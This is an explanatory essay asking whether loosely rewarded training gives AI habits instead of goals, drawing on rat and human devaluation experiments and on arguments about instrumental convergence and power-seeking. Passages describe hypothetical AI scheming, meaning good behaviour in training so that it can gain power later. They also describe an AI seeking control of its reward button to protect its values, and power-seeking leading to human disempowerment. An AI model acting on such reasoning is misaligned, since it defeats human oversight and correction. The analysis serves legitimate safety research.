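# Does loosely rewarded training produce AI with habits instead of goals?

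## What separates a habit from a goal-directed action?

Psychologists who study learning divide trained behaviour into goal-directed actions and habits. A goal-directed action depends on knowing what the action brings about and currently wanting that result. A habit is triggered by the situation in which it was trained, whatever the result is now worth. The two often look the same from the outside. A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food, or it may press because it has learned to press when in front of that lever, and an experimenter has to change something to find out which.

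The distinction matters for AI because the best-known argument that advanced AI will seek power concerns systems that pursue results. Rats sometimes keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want if, during training, extra pressing earned them little extra food. If loosely rewarded training had the same effect on neural networks, it might produce systems with habits instead of goals, and the argument would not apply to them, or not directly.

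### The argument that AI will seek power

The argument starts from AI systems that have goals and can plan. Such a system can pursue almost any final goal better if it stays in operation, keeps its goals unchanged, and acquires money, computing power and information. This idea is known as instrumental convergence, and its most prominent advocates are Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that most of these advantages are forms of power. Developers cannot yet be sure which goals their training produces, so a very capable system might end up with a goal that people do not share, recognise that people could switch it off or retrain it, and try to gain power over them first. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a version of the argument with six premises, ending in the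 permanent disempowerment of humanity. He put the chance of this by 2070 at about 5% and later raised it to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking depends on goals from the start, because power is useful only to a system that is trying to get something. He therefore restricts the argument to systems capable of what he calls agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to predict what their actions would cause and to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criterion. His standard example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco, which he contrasts with a hand jerking back from a hot stove. He considers ways of making the argument without planning and objectives, but thinks it is strongest when it relies on the expectation that something like planning will develop.

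Others also acknowledge that the argument depends on assumptions about agents' goals. Tarsney's formal treatment assumes that the agent maximises expected utility (it picks whatever has the best average result by its own ranking of outcomes), and he calls this assumption substantive. Thorstad, a critic of the argument, notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that many defences of it presuppose agents that have and optimise goals, and that this may not be obvious. The appeal to habits develops this point, but Thorstad sets it aside for a different objection. He argues that an agent can find power useful and still not seize it because it values other things too, just as he would not rob a bank although money would serve many of his goals.

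To make the question of whether a system "really has goals" precise enough to investigate, Carlsmith asks only whether the system is close enough to a planner for that description to predict its behaviour. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise accepts talk of a self-driving car's goal as long as it helps to predict what the car will do. This standard seems right, and it makes the animal experiments relevant, because habits and goal-directed actions lead to different predictions once the action's result loses its value.

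### Belief, desire and the devaluation test

Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, call behaviour goal-directed if it rests on both a belief that the action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome. Removing either one should weaken the action. During a power cut, people walking into a dark room still reach for the light switch. This is a habit because they do it without the belief; they want light but know the switch will not provide it.

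On an ordinary evening nobody could tell the difference, since reaching for the switch is also what a person would do on reflection. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, make this point about animals in general: behaviour that fits an animal's normal surroundings will appear rational there, whatever produces it, so researchers have to look at situations in which the usual link between action and result no longer holds. They describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because the signal had always come before food. Under a new arrangement each peck cancelled the food. The signal then stopped predicting food and the pecking died out, at which point food began to follow the signal again and the bird went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. (The pecking was a reaction to a signal for food and not a habit in the strict sense, but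 a casual observer would have credited the bird with trying to get fed.)

The standard test of whether a trained action is goal-directed is outcome devaluation, in which experimenters make the reward unwanted after training and see whether the action declines. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this with hungry rats and two foods, sugar pellets and grain pellets. Each rat earned one food by pressing a lever and received the other regardless of what it did. The experimenters then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused it. This was the earned food for one group and the other food for a control group. The experimenters then returned the lever and counted presses without delivering any food.

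The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less than the control group. Nausea or a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference, because both groups had been ill and had developed an aversion to one of the foods. Nor can a weaker aversion in the control group, because later tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The remaining explanation is that the rats connected the lever with the particular food it had produced. The finding held in two experiments, one with the foods on separate days and one with the foods alternating within each session.

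Withholding food during the test is essential. If the lever still delivered sugar pellets to rats that now found sugar disgusting, even a purely habitual rat would gradually press less, because pressing would now lead to an unpleasant experience. Its behaviour would end up looking goal-directed. Without pellets, a rat can rely only on what it has already learned, that pressing gave sugar and that sugar is now bad. It has never experienced the two together, so it must combine them itself.

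A decline in pressing after devaluation is good evidence that at least some of the pressing was goal-directed. The absence of a decline is harder to interpret, since the experimenter may have failed to change what the animal wanted. For example, Heyes and Dickinson note that one would expect a rat to value sugar water differently when it is thirsty instead of hungry, but its trained behaviour changes only if it has previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. The same difficulty arises with people. In several earlier studies, researchers devalued a snack by having participants eat it until they were full, and many kept responding for it, perhaps out of habit or perhaps because they wanted the snack for later. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) replaced food with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a monetary loss. Among 107 students,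 habit-like responding became much rarer, and it was more common in those for whom the devaluation had worked less well. Some apparent habits are therefore goal-directed actions aimed at something the experimenter did not think of, and anyone who runs a similar test on an AI system will face the same problem.

### Contingency, probability and delay

When people call a reward "loose", they can mean at least three things. The one that matters most here is the action-reward contingency, which is how much the chance or rate of reward changes with what the agent does. For a single action, psychologists measure it as

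ΔP = P(reward given action) − P(reward given no action).

A value of 1 means that the action always brings the reward and the reward never comes without it. At 0, the reward is equally likely with or without the action, and below 0, the action makes the reward less likely.

Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, varied both probabilities in people. Participants could press a space bar or leave it alone in each of 120 one-second slots, and after each block they rated how far pressing caused the reward, from −100 (always prevented it) to 100 (always caused it). These are the averages for the 27 healthy volunteers in four of the blocks:

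| Chance of reward with a press | Chance without a press | ΔP | Presses per slot | Causal rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 56 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.29 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 28 |

In the first three rows, a press is equally likely to be rewarded. Someone who pressed in every slot would expect 72 rewards in each of these blocks, while someone who never pressed would expect none in the first, 36 in the second and 72 in the third. Only the difference made by pressing changed, and the volunteers pressed less as it shrank. Contingency is therefore separate from reward probability, the chance that an action is rewarded. The second and fourth rows also show this, because they have the same ΔP but different reward probabilities.

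The volunteers with obsessive-compulsive disorder rated the causal link about as accurately as the healthy volunteers, but pressed more at a ΔP of 0.3. They had the relevant knowledge, but it guided their pressing less than it did in the healthy volunteers. This is why the definition of goal-directed action requires that behaviour depend on a belief, not just that the agent holds the belief or can report it.

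The third meaning is delay. A student who sits an exam in June and gets the result in August waits a long time for a reward that depends heavily on the work. Conversely, a reward can follow an action within a second even if it would have come anyway. Vaghi and colleagues point out that adding free rewards lowers the contingency without changing how close in time the action and reward are, and they take this closeness to drive habits.

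ΔP is a poor guide when rewards are rare. If a lever delivers a pellet on one press in twenty, and pellets never arrive without a press, ΔP is only 0.05, even though pressing twice as often earns twice as much food. For behaviour that an animal can repeat at any pace, a more useful measure is often how much the rate of reward rises with the rate of responding. This measure distinguishes ratio schedules, which give each response a fixed chance of reward, from interval schedules, in which a reward becomes available only after some time.

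### Policies, models and stored values

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the system so that it collects more reward. An episode is one complete attempt, such as a single game. The policy is the rule that turns situations into action probabilities, and the term applies whether the system is acting from habit or following a careful plan. In a neural network, the policy is stored in the weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. Deployment is the use of the system after training, usually with the weights fixed.

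Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe two broad ways of arriving at a good policy. A model-based system learns what its actions lead to and what those results are worth, and works out what to do by looking ahead. A model-free system does without such a model and stores, for each situation and action, an estimate of the reward to come. For an action that ends the episode, a common rule for updating the stored value Q is

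Q ← Q + η(r − Q),

where r is the reward just received and η, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning.

If a model-free system were trained like Adams and Dickinson's rats, with every press earning a pellet worth 1, Q would settle at 1. Illness then makes the pellet worthless, but Q stays at 1 because the lever is absent at the time. During the test r is 0, and with η at 0.1 the stored value falls to 0.9 after one press and about 0.35 after ten. The same happens if the illness followed the free pellet instead, so a model-free system would show no difference between the groups. A model-based system multiplies the chance that a press yields a pellet by the pellet's present worth, so it values a press at zero before the test begins. The two groups of rats did differ, which a stored value of this kind cannot explain.

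Because of this match, many researchers treat "habitual" and "model-free" as synonyms, and "goal-directed" and "model-based" likewise. The first pairing is disputed. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) agrees that habits and model-free learning both reflect past rewards instead of current goals, but argues that a model-free learner stores how good an action has been, whereas a habit in the classic sense is only a link from a cue to a response. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) adds that reward value entirely drives model-free learning, whereas a habit is supposed to be insensitive to value. In its experiments, choices that people had made more often in training became more habitual, and this kind of habit had little to do with the value-based measures. The study also found no evidence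 that the various laboratory tests of habit, including model-free learning, measure the same thing. The devaluation test defines a habit by what the behaviour depends on, so it can be used without settling which mechanism produces the behaviour.

Equating goal-directed behavior with model-based RL looks weaker still for large neural networks. In a reply to the forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that powerful model-free systems usually seem fairly goal-directed too, and gave the example of AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. Carlsmith was less sure about AlphaStar and left open whether it comes close enough to representing the long-term consequences of its moves. Neither view follows from the term "model-free", which describes how engineers trained the network. A network trained that way could still have learned to represent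 results and aim at them.

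## Do loose schedules really make animals act from habit?

Most of the evidence that loose rewards produce habits comes from rats pressing levers on ratio and interval schedules. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of earning a reward, which Perez and Dickinson compare to foraging from a source that never runs out. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after some time and stays available until the next press. They compare this to collecting nectar, which is replenished over time after each visit. The interval usually varies at random around an average, which is 30 seconds on a 30-second schedule.

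Each schedule has a feedback function, which gives the rate of reward Y for any rate of responding B. For a ratio schedule it is a straight line,

Y = nB,

where n is the chance that a press pays. Researchers still debate the exact form for interval schedules, but a widely accepted version is

Y = B / (tB + a),

where t is the average interval and a is a constant that depends on the conditions of the experiment. Suppose that one press in 20 pays on the ratio schedule, and that the interval schedule has an average interval of one minute (t = 1) and a = 1. The functions then give these rates:

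| Presses per minute | Pellets per minute, ratio | Pellets per minute, interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.667 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.976 |
| 80 | 4 | 0.988 |

A rat that goes from 40 to 80 presses a minute doubles its food on the ratio schedule but gets only about 1% more on the interval schedule. Interval schedules are loose in this sense, but only for an animal that already responds quickly. A rat that goes from one press a minute to two earns a third more food on the interval schedule, and a rat that stops pressing earns nothing on either schedule.

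### The yoked experiment of 1983

The first attempts to find a devaluation effect in rats that could press freely all failed. Perez and Dickinson point out that these studies used interval schedules, whereas Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule when they succeeded in 1981. The schedule may explain the difference, but rats on the two schedules also tend to differ in how often a press produces food and how much food they get per hour, and either could affect what they learn.

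Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) dealt with both possibilities by yoking, which means using one animal's results to set another's schedule. To match the probability of reward, they trained "master" rats on an interval schedule and gave other rats a ratio schedule with the same chance of a pellet per press. If a master earned a pellet on one press in 15, each press by its partner had a 1 in 15 chance of earning one. To match the rate of reward, they trained the masters on a ratio schedule and gave the other rats an interval schedule that delivered pellets at the masters' rate. They then gave all the rats a devaluation test.

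In both comparisons, devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained rats. Neither the probability nor the rate of reward can explain this difference. When the rates matched, the interval-trained rats pressed more slowly for the same amount of food, so each press was more likely to earn food. If a high chance of reward per press made an action goal-directed, the interval-trained rats should have been more sensitive to devaluation.

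After devaluation, the ratio-trained rats kept pressing, but in the comparison with matched probabilities their pressing fell to about the level of the interval-trained rats. Perez and Dickinson infer that both groups had acquired the same amount of habit, and that the ratio-trained rats had also been doing some goal-directed pressing. If so, the loose schedule produced as much habit as the tight one, but no goal-directed pressing.

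### The rate-correlation explanation

Dickinson (1985) proposed that an animal learns what its action causes by experiencing a correlation between how fast it responds and how fast rewards arrive. This correlation is strong on a ratio schedule, where pressing faster brings more pellets, but weak on an interval schedule, where an animal that already presses steadily gets hardly any more pellets when it speeds up.

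Perez and Dickinson turned this idea into a model. Their simulated rat remembers the last 400 seconds as 20 samples of 20 seconds each, counts the presses and pellets in each sample, and calculates the correlation between the two counts. A running average of this correlation gives the goal-directed strength, g. A separate habit strength, h, grows when a press pays and shrinks when it does not, with no record of what the reward was. The tendency to press then depends on the sum

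I × g + h,

where I is 1 if the animal wants the food and 0 after complete devaluation. When Perez and Dickinson simulated the matched-probability comparison, g reached about 0.4 by the third session of ratio training and stayed close to zero under interval training. Setting I to 0 therefore made a large difference to the ratio-trained animals and almost none to the others.

In the model, goal-directed control depends on the correlation an animal actually experiences, which the type of schedule alone does not determine. With long practice, rats press at a steady speed, so they can't learn how changing speed affects their rewards, even on a ratio schedule. This would explain why Adams (1982) found habits after extended training on ratio schedules. On a fixed interval schedule, rats slow down after each pellet and speed up as the next one comes due, so their pressing speed keeps varying. DeRusso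 and colleagues (2010) found that rats with extended training on such a schedule remained sensitive to devaluation, while rats on a random interval schedule did not.

Delay has a similar effect in the model, because a late pellet falls into a different memory sample from the press that earned it. Urcelay and Jonkman (2019) found that delaying food by 20 seconds abolished sensitivity to devaluation. The food still depended on pressing, so habits appeared even though the contingency itself had not been loosened.

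### Conflicting results in rats and mice

Perez and Dickinson cite several replications of the difference between ratio and interval training, but the most direct test of their explanation went against it. In *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation* (2019), Garr, Bushra and colleagues trained rats on random interval schedules and varied how strongly the rate of pressing correlated with the rate of reward. In their first experiment, the rats were goal-directed whether the correlation was strong or weak. In the second, food was scarcer, and the rats seemed to press from habit, again regardless of the correlation. A third experiment confirmed that the density of rewards mattered. In that experiment, extensive training on these interval schedules also led to goal-directed action, the opposite of what we would expect from both the rate-correlation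 model and common sense about practice.

*Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues, 2025) compared rats on schedules that made food available every 15 or every 45 seconds on average. After moderate training, only the rats on the 15-second schedule responded to devaluation, but with longer training those on the 45-second schedule did too. One proposed explanation is that a press and a pellet are less closely linked in time on the 45-second schedule, so rats take longer to learn that pressing produces the pellet. A rat that has not yet learned this will ignore devaluation, and a standard test will classify its behaviour as habit. The hopeful argument about AI therefore depends heavily on whether loose rewards prevent an agent from learning what its actions achieve or only delay that learning. Hu and colleagues suspect that the rats'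 goal-directed behaviour would give way to habit with still more practice.

Other experiments on practice have also produced conflicting results. Several laboratories have replicated the finding that long training makes rats insensitive to devaluation, but Jonkman and colleagues (2010) found that rats on an interval schedule remained sensitive throughout 20 sessions. A review, *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes an even longer experiment in which rats could earn pellets on a 30-second interval schedule only while a tone was playing. They learned to press 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and very little outside it. Devaluation reduced pressing after 4, 22 and even 66 sessions, although the loose schedule and obvious trigger seemed likely to produce a habit.

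A tight contingency can also produce habits quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (Vandaele, Pribut and Janak, 2017), rats earned sugar solution for every five presses. Ten rats that had the lever available all the time remained sensitive to devaluation in tests after 5, 22 and 43 sessions, but rats quickly became insensitive when the experimenters inserted the lever at the start of each trial. Hu and colleagues suggest that a cue that reliably predicts reward encourages habits, perhaps because the animal then needs to pay less attention to what it is doing. Making such cues less predictable has restored goal-directed control in several experiments. The tone may have failed to produce a habit because many of the tones would have ended without a pellet.

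A study of mice suggests that the schedules in these comparisons may also differ in reward and effort. Chevée, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, first trained mice on ratio and interval values common in the field. In the second phase of training, the interval group earned 0.67 rewards a minute at about 5 presses each, while the ratio group earned 0.12 a minute at about 25 presses each. Differences in behavior between groups like these could come from the amount of reward or effort instead of the contingency, so replications without yoking are weaker evidence than the 1983 experiment.

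Chevée and colleagues then matched the number of presses per reward and compared the schedules in mildly and strongly food-restricted mice. After seven days of training, each mouse had two tests on consecutive days, one after eating its fill of the sugar solution it had worked for and one after eating ordinary chow. They measured devaluation by the share of a mouse's test presses that came after chow. A share of 0.5 means no effect, and a higher share means that the mouse pressed less after filling up on sugar. Among 41 mice, neither the schedule nor the level of hunger significantly affected this share, but the order of the tests had a large effect. Strongly food-restricted mice from the interval group averaged 0.66 if the chow test came first and 0.32 if it came second. In both cases they pressed less on the second day, because they had mostly learned on the first that the lever no longer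 worked.

This null result is limited evidence. The ratio-trained mice did not show a devaluation effect either, so the test seems to have been too insensitive to reveal goal-directed control in any group. Chow was also an imperfect control because it was the animals' normal diet. The study does show that the testing procedure can produce a lack of difference between tests, so researchers need to balance the order of the tests and should preferably retrain animals between them.

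### Choosing and alternating between actions

In nearly all the experiments that produced habits on interval schedules, the animal had one lever and one food to earn. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) compared this setup with one that gave rats a choice. One group could move freely between two levers, one producing grain pellets and the other a sugar solution, each on its own interval schedule. A second group had a single lever for one of the foods and received the other at the same rate without doing anything. After 20 sessions, the experimenters devalued one of the foods.

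Rats trained with one lever pressed just as much when the food they had worked for was devalued as when the free food was. Rats trained with two levers pressed much less for the devalued food. They did so even when only one lever was available in the test, so the difference came from their training and not from having an alternative during the test. The result also rules out a rival explanation for habits on interval schedules, which is that these schedules reward pausing because a pellet is more likely to be ready the longer a rat waits. Both groups trained on the same kind of interval schedule, which rewarded pausing equally.

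Rate-correlation theory can explain the effect of choice. The rats changed levers about every 10 seconds. While a rat was at the grain lever, it neither pressed for sugar nor received any, and when it returned to the sugar lever, pressing and sugar deliveries rose together. Switching therefore created a correlation between pressing and reward on each lever that steady work at a single lever would not. This explanation requires the levers to produce different foods, because otherwise the same pellets keep arriving whichever lever the rat is pressing. Holland (2004) trained rats on two responses and found that they remained goal-directed after long training with two foods but not with one.

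Hu and colleagues tested whether the animal has to choose between levers. Over 15 sessions, they gave rats one lever at a time, alternating between two levers that produced different foods. For one group of 12 rats, both levers were on a rich schedule, with food available every 15 seconds on average. For another group of 12, both were on a lean schedule, with an average of 90 seconds. After one food was devalued, the rats on the lean schedule pressed the lever for that food less than the other lever, while those on the rich schedule showed no significant difference between levers.

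The lean schedule kept behaviour goal-directed, even though it was more than 20 times looser than the rich one. By the feedback function above, with a = 1, a rat pressing 20 times a minute would gain about 0.028 pellets from one more press a minute on the rich schedule and about 0.001 on the lean one. If looseness caused habits, the lean schedule should have made behaviour more habitual than the rich one did.

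Rats on the rich schedule had also earned about three times as many rewards, 1,400 against 470. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues swapped these totals by shortening the periods on the rich schedule to about a minute and lengthening those on the lean schedule to 24 minutes. Both groups then responded to devaluation. The rich schedule seems to have produced habits only after a great many rewards, whereas rats on the lean schedule remained goal-directed even after 1,400. In a third experiment, each rat alternated between a rich and a lean lever for the same kind of pellet. Devaluation reduced pressing on both levers. This is in some tension with Holland's result, although Holland used identical schedules for the two responses. The reduction was larger on the rich lever, but rats with an aversion to the pellets still pressed that lever more than the lean one. Hu and colleagues suggest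 that frequent rewards strengthen goal-directed control and habit at the same time.

The first experiment gives only weak statistical evidence that the rich and lean groups differed in their sensitivity to devaluation (p = 0.09 for the interaction). There was also no single-lever group, so the claim that alternation protected goal-directed control relies on a comparison with other studies. Kosaki and Dickinson included that control group, so their experiment is better evidence that training on more than one action matters.

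### Habits in people

People appear to notice the difference between the schedules. Reed (2001) had volunteers press a space bar in a fictional investment task, and they judged the key more effective at producing the outcome under ratio than under interval training, even when the probability or rate of the outcome was the same. In *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation*, participants also responded more under ratio schedules, whether the schedules were matched on probability or on rate. Neither finding shows that interval training gives people habits, because someone who works less when extra work earns little can still be working for the result.

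Evidence from devaluation tests in people is less encouraging. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported that volunteers who had pressed buttons for snacks over three days continued to do so after eating their fill, while those with one day of training cut back. For years this was the only published demonstration that extensive practice makes people insensitive to devaluation. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five attempts to produce the same effect, all of which failed:

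| Task | Participants | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 16 blocks of 20 seconds | 96 blocks of 20 seconds |

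In the shock experiment, participants pressed a left or right foot pedal to prevent a shock to the wrist on that side. The experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes. Responses to the signal for the disconnected shock fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other signal, and the amount of training made no significant difference. The effect of training came closest to significance in the noise experiment (p = 0.062), but its direction was inconsistent. People with 48 trials seemed somewhat less flexible than people with 4, while those with 96 did not. In the coin task, each participant learned some responses over three days and others in one day, and was equally good at withholding both once a coin had lost its value.

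The snack experiments, which repeated the method of Tricomi and colleagues, are the most relevant here because they used an interval schedule, with a snack available every 10 seconds on average. In New York, both groups pressed less for the snack they had just eaten their fill of, and the data moderately favoured the view that the amount of training made no difference. A loose schedule and thousands of presses were therefore not enough to make people act from habit. However, all participants alternated between two buttons and two snacks, and rats given this kind of training tend to remain goal-directed. De Wit and colleagues also varied only the amount of training and did not compare interval with ratio schedules. Their failures are therefore evidence that habits are not easy to produce in people, but the experiments did not directly test the effect of contingency.

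People with compulsive disorders often do poorly on devaluation tests, and researchers had tended to attribute this to unusually strong habits. De Wit and colleagues argued that if these tests do not detect the effects of practice, poor performance may instead reflect weak goal-directed control. Later attempts to measure human habits, including those by Nebe and colleagues and by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, have had mixed success.

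### How much weight the premise can bear

The animal evidence supports a fairly narrow claim. An animal that learns one action for one reward on a random interval schedule will sometimes keep responding after it stops wanting the reward, in conditions where a matched ratio schedule would have kept it sensitive to that change. The 1983 experiment is a good reason to believe this. A general law that looser contingencies produce more habit is much harder to defend, because Garr and colleagues varied the correlation directly and found no effect, and in Hu and colleagues' first experiment it was the leaner schedule that preserved goal-directed control. Reward density, delay, predictable cues, the length of training and the number of available actions all seem to matter, and some can outweigh the schedule.

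The premise is particularly hard to extend to AI because of the number of actions involved. Developers train modern language models on many kinds of tasks, such as writing code, solving mathematics problems and answering questions, which call for different actions and produce different results. In this respect the models resemble Kosaki and Dickinson's rats with two levers more than those with one, so the animal evidence, if anything, suggests goal-directed control. The resemblance is imperfect, because a prompt usually makes clear which task the model faces. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which cues signalled to rats which of two levers would be rewarded, and even choices between levers could then become insensitive to devaluation.

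## How does the hopeful argument get from rats to AI?

The hopeful argument starts with a finding about animals and ends with a prediction about AI:

1. A loose action-reward contingency makes animals more likely to act from habit.
2. Much AI training ties reward only loosely to what the system does.
3. A loose contingency affects neural networks in the same way as animals.
4. A policy made up of habits does not choose actions by weighing their outcomes.
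5. A system has to weigh outcomes in order to seek power.
6. Loosely rewarded training will therefore produce AI that seeks little power.

No published text appears to make the whole argument. Premise 1 is based on Dickinson's work on ratio and interval schedules. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* brought the psychologists' distinction into AI safety, after its author found it in a reinforcement learning textbook. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) comes closest to stating the later steps together, in an objection it tries to answer. According to that objection, model-free training produces many competing heuristics, each active in certain contexts, and a system built this way might not keep accumulating power. The objection applies to model-free training in general, whether or not the rewards are loose. Premise 5 comes from the instrumental convergence argument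 that Thorstad criticises.

Premise 1 holds only under fairly narrow conditions, as the experiments on rats and people show. Premise 2 depends on how developers reward their models, especially on whether checking the result of a whole attempt ties reward more tightly to action. To assess premise 3, we need to know what a network learns from loosely contingent reward and whether the effect requires separate habit and goal systems. Testing premise 4 requires some equivalent of devaluation for a deployed model. Premise 5 fails if habits can include ways of gaining power.

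The premises about AI matter more than the one about animals. If researchers showed directly that loose rewards give networks habits, the argument would no longer depend on the rat studies. Without such evidence, even a perfectly reliable effect in rats would only suggest a hypothesis about networks.

### Strong and weak versions

How hopeful the conclusion is depends on what a habit rules out. In the strong version of the argument, a loosely rewarded network represents no outcome. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* repeats Rohin Shah's example of two programs that play tic-tac-toe identically, one by working through the possible continuations and the other by looking up each position in a table. In the strong version, the network is like the program that uses the table.

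This is hard to believe of language models. They can usually predict what a computer command will do before they run it, so they must represent some outcomes. But representing an outcome doesn't mean acting on it, as the volunteers with obsessive-compulsive disorder showed.

On the weak version, loosely rewarded training makes a system pursue goals in fewer situations or over shorter periods. This fits Shah's view that habitual and goal-directed thinking lie on a spectrum, and the evidence that trained rats often show a mixture of the two. The weak version is more plausible, but even if it is true, the training would only reduce power-seeking by an unknown amount. A system that rarely plans could still plan when it has a chance to gain power.

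### What it would take to show that networks respond like rats

Similar behaviour is not enough to establish premise 3. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) ask when an experiment on an AI system can tell us about a psychiatric process in people. Their standard, which applies equally well to habits, calls for evidence that the system's history caused the change in its behaviour, that only a shared process can explain the change, and that the change fits one theory of that process better than its rivals.

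They illustrate the last requirement with learned helplessness. Dogs given shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades, researchers thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference. A rival theory held that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that animals with control learn to suppress it. Both theories predicted the same behaviour. Amat and colleagues distinguished between them by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were ending shocks by turning a wheel. These rats still learned to end the shocks, but a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which supported the rival theory.

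Insensitivity to devaluation is ambiguous in a similar way, since it can reflect incomplete learning as well as habit. Language models add another difficulty because their training text includes descriptions of how animals and people behave in psychology experiments. A model could reproduce the behavior described without sharing the process that produces it in animals and people. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or tried to induce comparable states in them, and none had ruled out this explanation.

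They also suggest a control that resembles yoking. One copy of a model earns rewards through its actions, while a second copy takes the same actions and receives the same rewards, but its rewards do not depend on what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an exact match would make this comparison uninformative. The algorithm calculates its updates from the record of situations, actions and rewards, so identical records would produce identical networks, whether or not the rewards depended on the actions. A useful experiment would let the second copy choose its own actions while it received the first copy's rewards, much as yoked rats press at their own pace. A difference between the copies in a later devaluation test would then be evidence for premise 3.

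### Turner on reward as a reinforcement schedule

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward is better understood as a reinforcement schedule than as something a trained system will end up wanting, as many people assume. When reward arrives, training makes certain actions more likely in similar situations, and in doing so shapes the computations inside the network.

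Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a can. This might strengthen a heuristic for grabbing trash that appears near the centre of the AI's view. If the AI later learns that the button causes these updates, Turner sees no reason why it should seize the button, because the computations that earned reward were about trash, not the button. Training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as earning reward. Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which are commonly used to train language models.

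This view partly supports the hopeful argument, because if reward shapes computations and doesn't simply install a goal, different reinforcement schedules might produce different kinds of computation. Turner has asked how these schedules turn into inner values and treats the answer as unknown.

However, Turner does not conclude that trained systems will lack goals. The trash-collecting computations come to work in many situations and steer towards a future where the trash has been put away. Turner even relies on instrumental convergence to argue that an intelligent AI of this kind would refuse to press its own reward button, because doing so would change its values and less trash would be collected. In a footnote, Quintin Pope remarks that such an AI would probably want control over the button to protect its values, which he calls power-seeking as opposed to reward-seeking.

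The trash example also has a tight contingency, because the person presses the button when the trash goes in the can. Turner does not compare tight schedules with loose ones, so the essay gives no reason to expect loose ones in particular to produce habits.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Carlsmith's *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* describes two ways a system might pursue goals. In a clean system, the goal is separate from the abilities used to pursue it and could be swapped for another. In a messy system, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate, so it is hard to tell the system's goals from its beliefs or skills.

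Carlsmith sees the difference between habits and goals as a spectrum, with humans somewhere in the middle. People can reason their way through a task they have never seen, but they also grab a cookie as they pass the jar without deciding to. More capable AI need not rely less on habits. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, although the same rules might fail with cryptocurrencies. Carlsmith expects AI systems at around human level, and perhaps somewhat above it, to still rely on heuristics to some extent.

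Carlsmith suggests that scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later, may require more goal-directedness than the training tasks do. This is probably the best published support for the weak version of the hopeful argument. A chatbot trained on short requests could earn much of its reward through local heuristics. To scheme, it would also have to base its good behaviour on a calculation about power and be ready to abandon that behaviour at the right moment, which would be impossible if training had completely fixed its heuristics.

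Carlsmith nevertheless regards messiness as quite compatible with power-seeking, and cites humans as an example. He also attributes messiness to the demands of the environment rather than to contingency. In his account, a need to adapt to many environments favours explicit reasoning, while a need to act quickly in a limited range of environments favours heuristics. Traders develop rules of thumb even though their profits depend heavily on their trades. If Carlsmith is right, developers who want to predict how habit-like a model will be should look first at the variety of its training tasks and the time it has to think.

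### Whether one goal is more compact than many habits

A common reply to views like Turner's is that training favours compact policies. Many settings of a network's weights can fit the training data. If a policy needs only a few of the weights, the others can take almost any value, so more settings produce that policy and training is more likely to find it. Separate rules for every situation need a lot of weights. A general problem-solver with one simple goal might need far fewer, much as a chess player who knows the rules and wants to win doesn't need to memorise every position. Training should therefore tend to replace many habits with a goal that produces the same behaviour.

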